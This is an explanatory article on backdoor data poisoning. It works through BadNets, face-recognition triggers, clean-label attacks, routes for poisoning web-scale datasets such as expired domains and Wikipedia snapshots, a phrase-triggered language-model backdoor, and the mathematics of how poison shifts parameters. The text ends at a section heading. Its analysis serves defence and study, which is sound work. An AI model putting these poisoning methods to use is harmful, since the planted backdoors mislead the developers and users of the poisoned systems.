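# Backdoor Data Attacks: How Poisoned Training Data Shifts a Model's Parameters

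## What a backdoor data attack is

In a backdoor data attack, an attacker adds or alters a small part of a machine-learning model's training set. The trained model then behaves normally unless a chosen pattern appears in its input, which triggers an output the attacker chose. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) using a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They copied some training images of stop signs, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit" and trained an image classifier on the enlarged set. The classifier labelled ordinary signs correctly 89.3% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the copies. It labelled stop signs with the yellow square "speed limit" 90.3% of the time. They also photographed a stop sign near their office after sticking a real Post-it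 note on it, and the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The yellow square is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor, and "speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. Most papers call the whole procedure "backdoor poisoning", as does the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey, uses "poisoning-based backdoor attacks". Triggers can also be non-visual, such as a combination of feature values in a malware classifier or a phrase in a language model. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor triggered by a phrase in a language model.

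### What the attacker can touch

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what they know. In the threat model for a backdoor data attack, the attacker can change some of the training data but cannot touch the training code or the model's weights. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses a strict version, in which the attacker does not know the model's architecture, the loss function or the optimisation algorithm and cannot query the model during training, while the defender controls the whole training process. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, also assume that the attacker cannot see the rest of the training set. Other authors allow the attacker to know more. Knowing the size of the training set, for example, can help an attacker choose better poison, but they can still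 influence the model only through ordinary training on the data they supplied. To use the backdoor, they must also be able to give the finished model an input containing the trigger.

An attacker who edits a model's weights directly, which NIST classifies as model poisoning, needs access to the model and can choose the new values. Inspecting the training data will not reveal this change. An attacker who can only alter the training data influences the weights indirectly, because the training algorithm computes them from the clean and poisoned examples together.

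The two routes lead to the same kind of object. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DEEPSWEEP*, write a backdoor as a pair, a change Δw to the model's parameters w (the numbers it learns in training, also called weights) and a trigger δ. If f(x; w) is the model's output on an input x, the pair has to satisfy two conditions:

f(x; w + Δw) = f(x; w) for every normal input x

f(x + δ; w + Δw) ≠ f(x; w + Δw) for the same input with the trigger added

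The first condition is an idealisation, since 89.3% is not quite 90.0%. The second allows any wrong answer, while an attacker with a target label wants a particular one. But the notation isolates the quantity that matters here, the parameter shift Δw. Nobody chooses Δw in a data attack, so it has to be calculated or measured.

### Two measures, and why a clean test set misses the attack

Researchers evaluate a backdoor with two measures. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. A successful attack has a high attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy about the same as it would have been without the attack.

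Suppose a company trains a sign classifier and tests it on 1,000 clean images, while someone who knows the trigger tests it on 200 stop signs with the sticker. The figures below are invented.

| Training data | Clean images classified correctly | Stickered stop signs classified as "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| Without poison | 950 of 1,000 (95.0%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| With poison | 948 of 1,000 (94.8%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |

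The company can fill in only the middle column, because it doesn't know to test for the sticker, and only one of the two rows, because it trained one model. Even with both rows, it would learn little, because at 95% accuracy the sampling error on 1,000 images is about 0.7 percentage points, more than three times the gap between the two models. Testing on more clean images would reduce the sampling error, but the company still couldn't fill in the right-hand column.

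Gu and colleagues got similar results in another experiment, where they attacked a classifier of handwritten digits using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They ran the attack once for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the unpoisoned network, and was sometimes slightly lower. Poisoning meant to worsen a model's overall performance, for instance by flipping labels, is easier to notice because, as NIST points out, it usually causes a large drop in the standard performance figures.

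Both measures can mislead. In the traffic-sign experiments, the average hid a fall in clean accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 82.9%, or to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. A breakdown by class could have made a tester suspicious, but only with an unpoisoned model for comparison. The success rate should also be compared with an unpoisoned model's results on the same triggered inputs, because a trigger can cause errors without a backdoor. In the same experiments, the yellow square cut an unpoisoned network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. Definitions of success vary too. Chen and colleagues count a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, which is a stricter standard than most.

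### The first results

Data poisoning predates backdoor attacks. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. It credits BadNets with the first backdoor poisoning attack, with Chen and colleagues working concurrently.

The two 2017 papers assume quite different attackers. In BadNets, the victim outsources training to the attacker, who may change anything, including the returned parameters. Gu and colleagues mainly poisoned the training set, but for some of the digit attacks they also had to adjust the step size and batch size to get training to converge. Their results are good evidence that a network of fixed architecture can hold a backdoor, but somewhat weaker evidence of what an attacker can achieve without access to the training settings.

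Chen and colleagues set out to close that gap. They attacked a face-recognition model trained on about 600,000 images. In one experiment, they took a single photograph as the trigger, made five slightly noisy copies of it, labeled them with another person's name and added them to the training data. In all ten repetitions, the model then assigned that name to the photograph and to all 20 fresh noisy copies. A trigger that works on anybody's face needs more poisoned images. When the trigger was a pair of glasses pasted onto other people's photographs, 57 poisoned images, or roughly one in ten thousand, gave an attack success rate of around 90%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% without poison, and glasses of a different design did not activate the backdoor.

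Fifty-seven images are not enough for every trigger, though. When Chen and colleagues faded the glasses in the training images to a fifth of full opacity, 57 images with purple sunglasses still gave a success rate above 90%, but 57 with large black-framed glasses gave 7.25%. They suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because sunglasses change a larger area around the eyes. With 577 images, every pattern they tried had a success rate above 90%.

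### What training does with an example

To see why so few examples can have such an effect, one needs a little of the mathematics of training. Take a training set of n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. A loss function ℓ gives a number for each example that is small when the model's output agrees with the label and large when it does not. Training looks for parameters that make the following total small:

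L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the average loss over the training set. The second is regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared parameters, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows as a parameter moves away from zero, so a parameter stays large only if its size lowers the average loss enough to offset the penalty.

For a network with millions of parameters nobody can solve for the best w directly, so training goes downhill in small steps. The gradient ∇L(w) is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases a little. Computing it over the whole training set at every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent instead draws a small random batch of b examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite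 direction:

w ← w − η [ (1/b) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w) + λw ]

Here the sum runs over the batch, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. A poisoned example contributes its gradient to the sum in the same way as a clean one.

A linear classifier shows what that contribution is. It computes the weighted sum w·x and answers +1 if the result is positive or zero and −1 if it is negative. A common choice of loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), which is zero once an example is on the correct side with enough margin. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) analyses this loss with a regularisation term. The gradient of the hinge loss itself is −yx while the example is short of its margin and zero afterwards. (At the kink where the loss reaches zero, the proper term is subgradient.)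 Each example short of its margin therefore adds (η/b)yx to the parameters, which moves them towards inputs labelled +1 and away from inputs labelled −1.

Suppose the trigger is one bright pixel in the corner of an image, and the poisoned examples are labeled +1. In Gu and colleagues' digit data, that corner is dark in every clean image, so the pixel's value is zero. In a linear classifier trained on such data, the clean examples would therefore contribute nothing to that pixel's weight, whatever their labels. The poisoned examples would increase the weight whenever they appeared in a batch and were not yet fitted. Only the penalty would reduce it, by multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. A few poisoned examples can therefore determine this weight. The digit classifier in BadNets was a convolutional network, so this linear example illustrates the principle but does not describe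 that experiment.

Usually there is some contest, and then its outcome depends on curvature. The gradient gives the slope at the current parameters. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the rate at which the slope changes as the parameters move. At a minimum w* the slope is zero, and for a smooth loss a small move u away from it raises the loss by about

L(w* + u) − L(w*) ≈ ½ uᵀHu

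The loss rises steeply when the parameters move either way along a direction of high curvature, but they can move a long way along a direction of low curvature while barely raising the loss.

If new examples exert a small constant push p in a direction where the old loss has curvature h, the parameter moves a distance u = p/h, where the slope of the old loss balances the push. A push of 0.01 moves it by 0.01 where the curvature is 1, and by 1 where the curvature is 0.01. Regularisation adds λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.09, the first move barely changes, to 0.01/1.09, or about 0.009, while the second falls to a tenth of what it was, 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. The penalty therefore restrains the parameters most in directions where the data give little curvature. The weight on the corner pixel is the extreme case because the clean data give it no curvature at all. It stops moving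 only because of the penalty and because the poisoned examples stop pushing once the model fits them.

If a share φ of the training set is poisoned, the average loss splits into two parts:

L(w) = (1 − φ) L_clean(w) + φ L_poison(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

L_clean and L_poison are the average losses on the clean and the poisoned examples. The parameter shift is the difference between the values of w that training reaches with and without the poison. This difference is meaningful only if the two runs are otherwise the same, including the starting parameters and, as nearly as possible, the order of the batches. Two runs of stochastic gradient descent on identical clean data will generally end at different parameters if their random draws differ, and a comparison that ignores this would attribute the effect of chance to the poison.

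## Describing what was done to the training data

To calculate a parameter shift, an analyst first needs to know five things that go into L_poison: which examples the attacker chose, what the trigger changes in them, what label they carry (or, for a language model, what text follows the trigger), how many there are, and at what point in training they appear. The table lists these for two published attacks, the glasses attack by Chen and colleagues and the attack with correctly labelled images from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019).

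| Entry | Glasses on faces (Chen and colleagues) | Pattern in a corner (Turner and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples chosen | Photographs of other people | Images of the target class only |
| Change to the input | Glasses pasted onto the face | A slight distortion, then a small black-and-white pattern |
| Label | The name of the target person | Unchanged, and correct |
| Number | 57 in about 600,000 (0.01%) | 75 in 50,000 (0.15%) |
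| Place in training | Throughout a single run | Throughout a single run |

Papers differ in the total they use to calculate the percentage of poisoned examples. Turner and colleagues report it as a share of one class. Their dataset, CIFAR-10, has ten classes of equal size, so 6% of a class is 0.6% of the training set. Here the poison fraction φ always refers to the whole training set. If an attacker adds m examples to n clean ones, φ = m/(n + m). If the attacker alters m of the n examples instead, φ = m/n, and the run without poison has to include the original versions of those m examples.

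The training code can also change how often poisoned examples are used in training. Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person in every pass, so that people with many photographs would not dominate. If the target person had 100 clean photographs and 57 poisoned ones, about 33 of that person's 90 draws would be poisoned. That is 0.028% of the 115,470 draws in total. The training objective should use this share, which is three times the poisoned share of the stored dataset.

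Where poisoned data enters training matters most for language models, which developers train in stages. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list pretraining, fine-tuning and preference alignment as separate points of entry. Each stage has its own objective and its own φ. A hundred poisoned examples make up 1% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000, but only 0.00001% of a pretraining set of a billion documents. The number of times the model sees each example also matters. Turner and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with 50 images per step, so the model saw each of the 75 poisoned images about a hundred times.

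### The poisoned set as a mixture

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, treat the training set as random draws from two sources. With probability 1 − φ a draw is an ordinary example. With probability φ it is an example to which the attacker has added the trigger and given the target label. In symbols,

P_train = (1 − φ) P_clean + φ P_poison

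Averaging the loss over this mixture gives the two-part objective from the previous section, whose poisoned part can now be written out:

L_poison(w) = average of ℓ(f(T(x); w), t) over the chosen examples x

T(x) is the input after the attacker has changed it, and t is its label. The choice of examples to poison determines which x enter the average, the number of poisoned examples determines φ, and the point in training where they appear determines which stage's objective contains the term.

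For a language model, t is a passage of text. Its loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens (roughly, words) of the continuation, where p is the probability the model gives each token based on the trigger and all the text before that token. The same form covers image generators. Wang and colleagues trained one to draw handwritten digits on request and added an eleventh request, "10", paired with pictures of a 7 with a square in the corner. The model learned to draw the marked 7 for that request and still drew ordinary digits for the others.

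### Why the model learns both tasks

A term with a weight of 0.01 or less can still affect what the model learns alongside a term with a weight of 0.99, because the two terms mostly concern different inputs. If they favored different answers for the same inputs, the term with the larger weight would dominate.

Take two labels, "stop" and "speed limit", with "speed limit" as the target. Let c(x) be how common an input x is in the clean data, b(x) how common it is in the poisoned data, and p_clean(x) the probability of "stop" given x in the clean data. From the formulas in the appendix by Wang and colleagues, the most accurate probability of "stop" on the mixture is

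p_mix(x) = p_clean(x) · (1 − φ)c(x) / [(1 − φ)c(x) + φb(x)]

The fraction is the share of clean examples among all training examples that look like x. Suppose φ is 1% and p_clean(x) is 0.98. For a sign without the sticker, b(x) is nearly zero, so the probability of "stop" stays at 0.98. For a sign with a sticker that is 10,000 times as common in the poisoned data as in the clean data, the fraction is 0.99/(0.99 + 100), and the probability falls to about 0.01. If the attacker had picked a feature equally common in both, such as a blue sky, the probability would have fallen only to 0.97. With φ at 1%, clean and poisoned examples contribute equally when an input is 99 times as common in the poisoned data as in the clean data.

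A model flexible enough to fit both tasks minimises the sum by giving the clean answer where clean data dominate and the attacker's answer where poisoned data dominate. A model too rigid to do both must compromise, and the result then depends on the weights 1 − φ and φ, which usually favour the clean task.

The formula describes an ideal predictor, and Wang and colleagues also bound how far a trained model can fall short of it. If R is the model's expected error on the mixture, its error on clean inputs is at most R/(1 − φ) plus a term for the overlap between clean and triggered inputs. On triggered inputs, the bound is R/φ plus a similar term. At φ = 1%, that multiplies R by 1.01 for clean inputs and by 100 for triggered ones. For the 57 pairs of glasses, the second factor would be about 10,000, so the bound is useless there even though the attack worked. The theory explains well why clean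 accuracy survives, but it is much less help in explaining why very small amounts of poison succeed. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens as φ goes to zero.

### Altered labels and correct labels

The stop-sign and glasses attacks are called dirty-label attacks because they put wrong labels on the poisoned examples. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. One reason is that a person reading the data can spot a wrong label, such as "no hate speech" on a tweet full of hate speech (*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, 2025). The attacker may also be unable to change the labels, since they often come from human annotators or a trusted pipeline (*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, 2025).

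If the poisoned images keep their correct labels, a model can fit the training data without learning a backdoor. Suppose the target label is "bird". With altered labels, L_poison contains frogs with the pattern labelled "bird", while L_clean contains frogs without it labelled "frog". To fit both, the model must use the pattern or memorise individual images. With correct labels, L_poison contains only birds. Frogs with the pattern appear in neither term, so a model that ignores the pattern can make both losses small. If a backdoor still forms, it is because training happened to reach a solution that uses the pattern.

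The gradient shows how weak that preference is. In a linear classifier with the logistic loss, an example pushes the weight on the trigger in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the example's label. Once the model recognises birds, a correctly labelled bird might have p = 0.99 and push with a strength of 0.01. A frog labelled "bird" might have p = 0.01 and push with 0.99, or 99 times as hard. (At the very start of training the model recognises nothing, and the two push about equally.)

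Turner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. With altered labels, 75 poisoned images made the attack very effective. When they added the same pattern only to correctly labelled images, poisoning 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the target class gave a success rate above 50% for just one of the ten classes. They then made the images harder to recognise before adding the pattern. One version used small changes that raised the loss of a separately trained classifier, and another used an image generator to move each picture slightly towards a different class. They kept the changes small enough that every image they inspected still matched its label. With the first version, 75 images gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Making the images harder to recognise had lowered p, which left a larger gradient for learning the trigger.

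Two further measurements support that account. During training, the loss on the poisoned images was as low as on clean ones, but it stayed high when the researchers removed the trigger pattern from those images. The model was relying on the pattern and had not learned to recognise the pictures underneath. When they obscured the content with random noise instead, a little noise helped the attack but a lot made it fail. Their explanation is that a model trained on pictures with almost no content learns to use the trigger only when the image offers no other useful information, whereas at test time the trigger has to override a clear picture of a frog.

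The extra difficulty of clean-label poisoning depends on the attack. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) says that earlier clean-label attacks needed a higher poison fraction and had a lower success rate. But *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports similar results for its clean-label and dirty-label versions across poison fractions. *Checkerboard* (2026) generates its pattern from a fixed formula, with no separately trained model, and reports that the attack works with little poison. It attributes this to the pattern shifting the model's internal features strongly and consistently enough to compete with the content of the image. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that correctly labelled poison will show signs of distortion.

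### What the trigger changes

Many image triggers fit one formula, which generalises the ones Chen and colleagues use:

T(x) = x + α m ⊙ (k − x)

Here k is the pattern, m is a mask that is 1 where the pattern applies and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and α between 0 and 1 is the trigger strength. A patch such as the yellow square has a small mask and α = 1, so it replaces the pixels under it. A blended pattern covers the whole image faintly, at low α. The change T(x) − x depends on the image even when the pattern is fixed, because a white patch changes a dark corner more than a light one. Wang and colleagues simplify by adding the same vector to every input, which is exact for a patch on a uniform background and an approximation otherwise.

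The trigger's strength in training and its strength at test time need separate entries. Turner and colleagues trained with a faint pattern. Wherever this gave a success rate above 20%, using the full-strength pattern at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. T should also describe what the model receives after preprocessing. When their training code randomly flipped and cropped the images, a pattern in one corner became almost useless, but a pattern repeated in all four corners worked better than it did without the flips and crops.

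Some triggers differ from one input to the next. Wang and colleagues cite one method that warps each image slightly and another that hides a string in each image as faint noise computed for that image. Because no single vector represents such a trigger in pixel space, the analyst has to look for a common direction in the network's internal features or treat the trigger as a family of changes.

A text trigger adds words. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* gives an invented example in which a model answers a question about a public figure normally, but insults her if the question ends with the made-up word "alimir123". ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that the trigger in the 250-document experiment was "sudo" and the continuation was gibberish. A word is either present or absent, so α has no obvious scale for text.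 One can measure the change in the model's word vectors, but the attacker cannot adjust it smoothly.

Poisoned training examples don't have to contain the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes text attacks in which the poisoned sentences share no words with the phrase that later activates the backdoor, and image attacks in which the poisoned images resemble triggered images only in the network's internal features. In these attacks, T in L_poison differs from the change the attacker makes at test time, and searching the data for a suspected trigger phrase would find nothing.

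Most attacks have one target label. If an attack has several, each with its own trigger, the poisoned term becomes a sum, φ₁L₁(w) + φ₂L₂(w) + …, and each backdoor gets only its own share of the poisoned data. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* notes that one published detection method does not suit the paper's attack because the method assumes a patch and a single target. A description of the training data that assumes them without evidence would not suit that attack either.

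### How poison gets into a pipeline

How the data arrive often determines some of the five entries. Zhao and colleagues list public datasets, web scraping, outside data vendors and federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model on their own data. A vendor who supplies both images and labels can alter either. So can an insider, and Chen and colleagues argue that one compromised member of a data collection team could insert a few dozen examples. Data can also come from a system's own users. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, assume that developers repeatedly fine-tune a deployed model on data from its operation.

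Scraping gives an attacker less control, but Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that it can be enough. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can choose what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. The buyer could change the pictures but not the captions, so the label entry was fixed, though the buyer could look for captions that suited the attack.

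To test whether that was enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a particular image as intended in 60% of cases. This attack had no trigger and targeted single images, so it is evidence about the route and about small amounts of poison in general, not about backdoors. The researchers also described a route through Wikipedia. Editors there usually remove vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before one of the site's regular snapshots stays in that snapshot and in any training set built from it.

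Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains for this purpose and found none. They warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, and six then adopted checks that a downloaded file matches the original. Such checks don't detect material that was already poisoned when the dataset's compilers first collected it.

Language model developers filter the pages they scrape, and it was unclear whether planted text would survive. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) followed planted content through crawling, text extraction and filtering. It found that public comments on web pages are a viable way into pretraining data, while automatically placed advertisements are unlikely to get through. A page from a reputable site can therefore contain text its publisher didn't write, so a list of trusted domains is weak evidence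 that φ is zero.

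## Calculating how far the fitted parameters move

With real poison, two things complicate the rule that a push p moves a parameter by p/h, where h is the curvature. A model has many parameters whose curvatures interact, so the Hessian H replaces h, and the push weakens as the model begins to fit the poisoned examples. Adding the poison to the objective gradually makes both complications manageable, because the parameters then follow a path whose direction can be calculated at every point.

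### Turning up the poison

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, multiply the loss on the poisoned examples by a number β that rises from 0 to 1. Applied to the two-part objective, this gives

F(w, β) = (1 − φ) L_clean(w) + βφ L_poison(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

At β = 0 the poison has no effect, and at β = 1 it has its full weight. Let w(β) be the parameters that minimise F for a given β. The parameter shift is then w(1) − w(0). (A real run without poison would give the clean loss a weight of 1 instead of 1 − φ, but for small φ this hardly changes the answer.)

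At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so for every β

(1 − φ)∇L_clean(w) + βφ∇L_poison(w) + λw = 0

Now increase β slightly. The slope changes directly, by φ∇L_poison per unit of β, because the poison counts for more. It also changes because the parameters move, by H dw/dβ. These two changes have to cancel if the slope is to stay at zero:

H dw/dβ + φ∇L_poison(w) = 0

dw/dβ = −H⁻¹ φ∇L_poison(w)

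where H = (1 − φ)H_clean + βφH_poison + λI, and I is the identity matrix.

The poison pushes the parameters along the vector −φ∇L_poison. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the part of this push along each eigenvector of H (a direction that H only scales) by the curvature in that direction. In a direction the clean data don't use, such as the weight on the corner pixel, H_clean contributes nothing, so only the penalty and the poison's own curvature limit how far the parameters move.

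The derivation needs a loss with second derivatives and an H that has an inverse. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), which analyses the poisoning of linear regression, notes that ridge regression (least squares with this penalty) meets the second condition because the penalty adds λI to the Hessian. Adding the penalty also guarantees an inverse for any other convex loss (one that never curves downwards), as long as λ is above zero. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because their loss is not convex.

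### A model with two inputs

A linear model with two inputs illustrates the formula and can be solved by hand. Input 1 equals the point's true class, +1 or −1. Input 2 is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 in clean data. Clean points make up 95% of the training set. The other 5% are class −1 points to which the attacker has added the trigger and whose labels the attacker has changed to +1. The loss on a point is ½(1 − y w·x)², and the model predicts +1 when the score w·x is positive.

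For a clean point of either class, y w·x is simply w₁. A poisoned point has inputs (−1, 1) and label +1, so its y w·x is w₂ − w₁. The full objective is therefore

F = 0.95 · ½(1 − w₁)² + 0.05 · ½(1 + w₁ − w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

Setting both slopes to zero gives two equations:

−0.95(1 − w₁) + 0.05(1 + w₁ − w₂) + λw₁ = 0

−0.05(1 + w₁ − w₂) + λw₂ = 0

Rearranging the second equation gives w₂ = (1 + w₁) · 0.05/(0.05 + λ). Fitting the poisoned points perfectly would require w₂ = 1 + w₁, but w₂ reaches only a fraction φ/(φ + λ) of that value, which is a half when λ = 0.05 and a third when λ = 0.1. Substituting for w₂ in the first equation gives the weights.

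| | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights without poison | (0.950, 0) | (0.905, 0) |
| Weights with poison | (0.902, 0.951) | (0.846, 0.615) |
| Score of a clean point of class −1 | −0.902 | −0.846 |
| Score of the same point with the trigger | +0.049 | −0.231 |
| Answer with the trigger | +1 | −1 |

All four models classify every clean point correctly, but only the poisoned model with λ = 0.05 has a working backdoor. The attack succeeds only if w₂ exceeds w₁, because the trigger has to outweigh the class input. Setting w₂ = w₁ in the equations gives a threshold of λ ≈ 0.056. Every triggered point here is identical, so the attack success rate jumps from 0% to 100% as λ falls below that threshold. With real images, the scores vary, so the change is gradual.

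The poisoned model with λ = 0.1 still has a large trigger weight, because the poison raised w₂ from 0 to 0.615. Its attack success rate is zero, so an analyst who tested it with the trigger might conclude that the poison had done nothing. A stronger trigger at test time could still change the model's answer. If input 2 were 1.5 instead of 1, the score would be 1.5 × 0.615 − 0.846 = +0.077.

### The first-order estimate

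So far we have solved the equations directly, which is possible because the loss is quadratic and there are only two weights. For larger models, an analyst would like to avoid solving for w(1). The approach that requires the least computation is to calculate dw/dβ once, at β = 0, and assume that the parameters keep moving in that direction at the same rate.

At λ = 0.05 the unpoisoned weights are (0.95, 0). The gradient of the poisoned term there is 0.05 × 1.95 × (1, −1) = (0.0975, −0.0975), so the poison pushes w₁ down and w₂ up with equal force. The curvatures are very unequal. Along w₁ the curvature is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.00, while along w₂ it is 0.05, all of it from the penalty. Dividing gives

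dw/dβ = (−0.0975/1.00, 0.0975/0.05) = (−0.0975, 1.95)

The same push moves the trigger weight 20 times as fast as the class weight, which is why a backdoor can grow while clean accuracy barely changes. Adding the estimated shift to the starting weights gives (0.853, 1.95), but the true weights are (0.902, 0.951). The estimated shift is in the right direction, but it makes the trigger weight about twice its true value.

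The error comes from the poison's own curvature, which is absent from H at β = 0. As β rises, the poisoned examples add up to 0.05 to the curvature along w₂ and double the resistance. The smaller the penalty, the worse the estimate becomes:

| λ | Trigger weight, estimated | Trigger weight, exact | Score with trigger, estimated | Score with trigger, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 1.64 | +9.06 | +0.67 |
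| 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.95 | +1.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.62 | +0.14 | −0.23 |

The error is smallest at λ = 0.1, but there the estimate predicts a working backdoor that does not exist. At λ = 0.01 the estimate is six times too large, and as λ approaches zero it grows without limit while the exact trigger weight approaches 2. First-order estimates are therefore least accurate in the directions that matter most for backdoors, where the clean data leave the loss flat.

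A simple correction includes the poison's curvature by using the Hessian at β = 1 with the gradient at w(0). At λ = 0.05, that Hessian has 1.05 and 0.10 on the diagonal and −0.05 elsewhere, and the corrected step is (−0.048, 0.951). Adding this step to w(0) gives the exact weights, because the slope of a quadratic loss changes at a constant rate. For other losses the correction is approximate, and an analyst can improve it by repeating the calculation at the new weights.

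### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà and colleagues use the path w(β) to compare how readily different models learn a backdoor. Their backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, as β goes from 0 to 1. If the curve drops at low β, the model learns the backdoor even when the poison counts for much less than the clean data. The steepness of the curve at β = 0 is

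dL/dβ = −∇L · H⁻¹ · φ∇L_poison

with ∇L the gradient of the loss on the triggered test inputs. This is an influence function, a first-order estimate of how a test loss changes when a training example gets slightly more weight, summed over all pairs of triggered test inputs and poisoned training examples. Koh and Liang had used influence functions in 2017 to find the training examples most responsible for a prediction. Cinà and colleagues rescale the result so that it lies between −1 and 1:

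backdoor learning slope = −(2/π) arctan(dL/dβ at β = 0)

A slope near 0 means the model hardly responds to the poison, and a slope near 1 means it responds very quickly. In the two-input example, dL/dβ is −3.99 at λ = 0.05, which gives a slope of 0.84, and −1.99 at λ = 0.1, which gives a slope of 0.70. The slope ranks the two models correctly but doesn't show that a threshold lies between them.

Two further measures describe the parameters. ρ is the length of the weight vector w(β), and ν is half of one minus the cosine of the angle between w(0) and w(β), so ν is 0 if the vector keeps its direction and 1 if it reverses. In the example, at λ = 0.05, ρ rises from 0.95 to 1.31 and the vector turns by 46°, which makes ν 0.16. At λ = 0.1, ρ rises from 0.90 to 1.05 and the vector turns by 36°, which makes ν 0.10. Neither measure is the parameter shift itself, and ρ alone would miss a shift that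 turned the vector without changing its length.

The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. For the convex models, the researchers chose three pairs of classes from each dataset, such as 7 against 1 or airplane against frog, with 1,500 training and 500 test images per pair. These models were logistic regression, ridge regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which can learn curved boundaries. They took raw pixels as input on MNIST and features from AlexNet, a pretrained image network, on the other two datasets.

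For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the trigger was a random patch in the lower right corner, 3 × 3 pixels for MNIST and 8 × 8 for CIFAR-10. For Imagenette, it was a faint pattern over the whole image. Each class had its own patch because a linear model cannot link one trigger to two different answers. In the two-input example, the trigger adds w₂ to the score whatever the class. The poison fraction was usually 10%, about a thousand times that of the glasses attack on face recognition, so these results describe how the factors interact but not how little poison is enough.

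Cinà and colleagues found that the curve fell faster with weaker regularisation, more poison (they compared 1%, 10% and 20%) and a larger or more visible trigger. Flexible models learned the backdoor quickly even with 1% poison, while strongly regularised ones generally learned it slowly. The loss on clean test images stayed almost constant in models flexible enough to learn both the original task and the backdoor.

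The researchers also found settings at which clean accuracy was high and the backdoor failed, as in the λ = 0.1 column of the example. There were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger. The researchers recommend regularising as strongly as possible while keeping clean accuracy acceptable. They suggest using the slope to search for good settings, since this avoids retraining on poisoned data for each one.

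In the linear classifiers, ρ grew as β increased, and an SVM's weight map showed new large values in the corner where the trigger sat. The curved-boundary SVM could learn the backdoor without any growth in ρ if it was already flexible enough. The classifiers for 5 against 2 could too, as their weights were already large before the attack. Backdoor poison therefore often lengthens the weight vector, but a model whose weight vector hasn't grown may still be backdoored.

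One sentence in the paper contradicts its main claim by saying that the safe region for linear classifiers consists of "low-regularized classifiers". The figures and their descriptions support the opposite. The paper reports steeper logistic and ridge curves for a small λ than for a large one. A few paragraphs after the odd sentence, the discussion of the same slope plots attributes the robust models to strong regularisation. The error may come from confusing λ with C = 1/λ, which SVM software normally uses, since a large C means weak regularisation. Two captions elsewhere seem to contain the same confusion, because they describe an SVM with λ = 0.001 as less complex than one with λ = 0.01, although a smaller penalty allows more complexity. The 2022 preprint by Cinà and colleagues has the same sentence and captions. An analyst should follow the main claim here and check in any paper whether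 λ multiplies the penalty or the loss.

### Closed-form results for ridge regression

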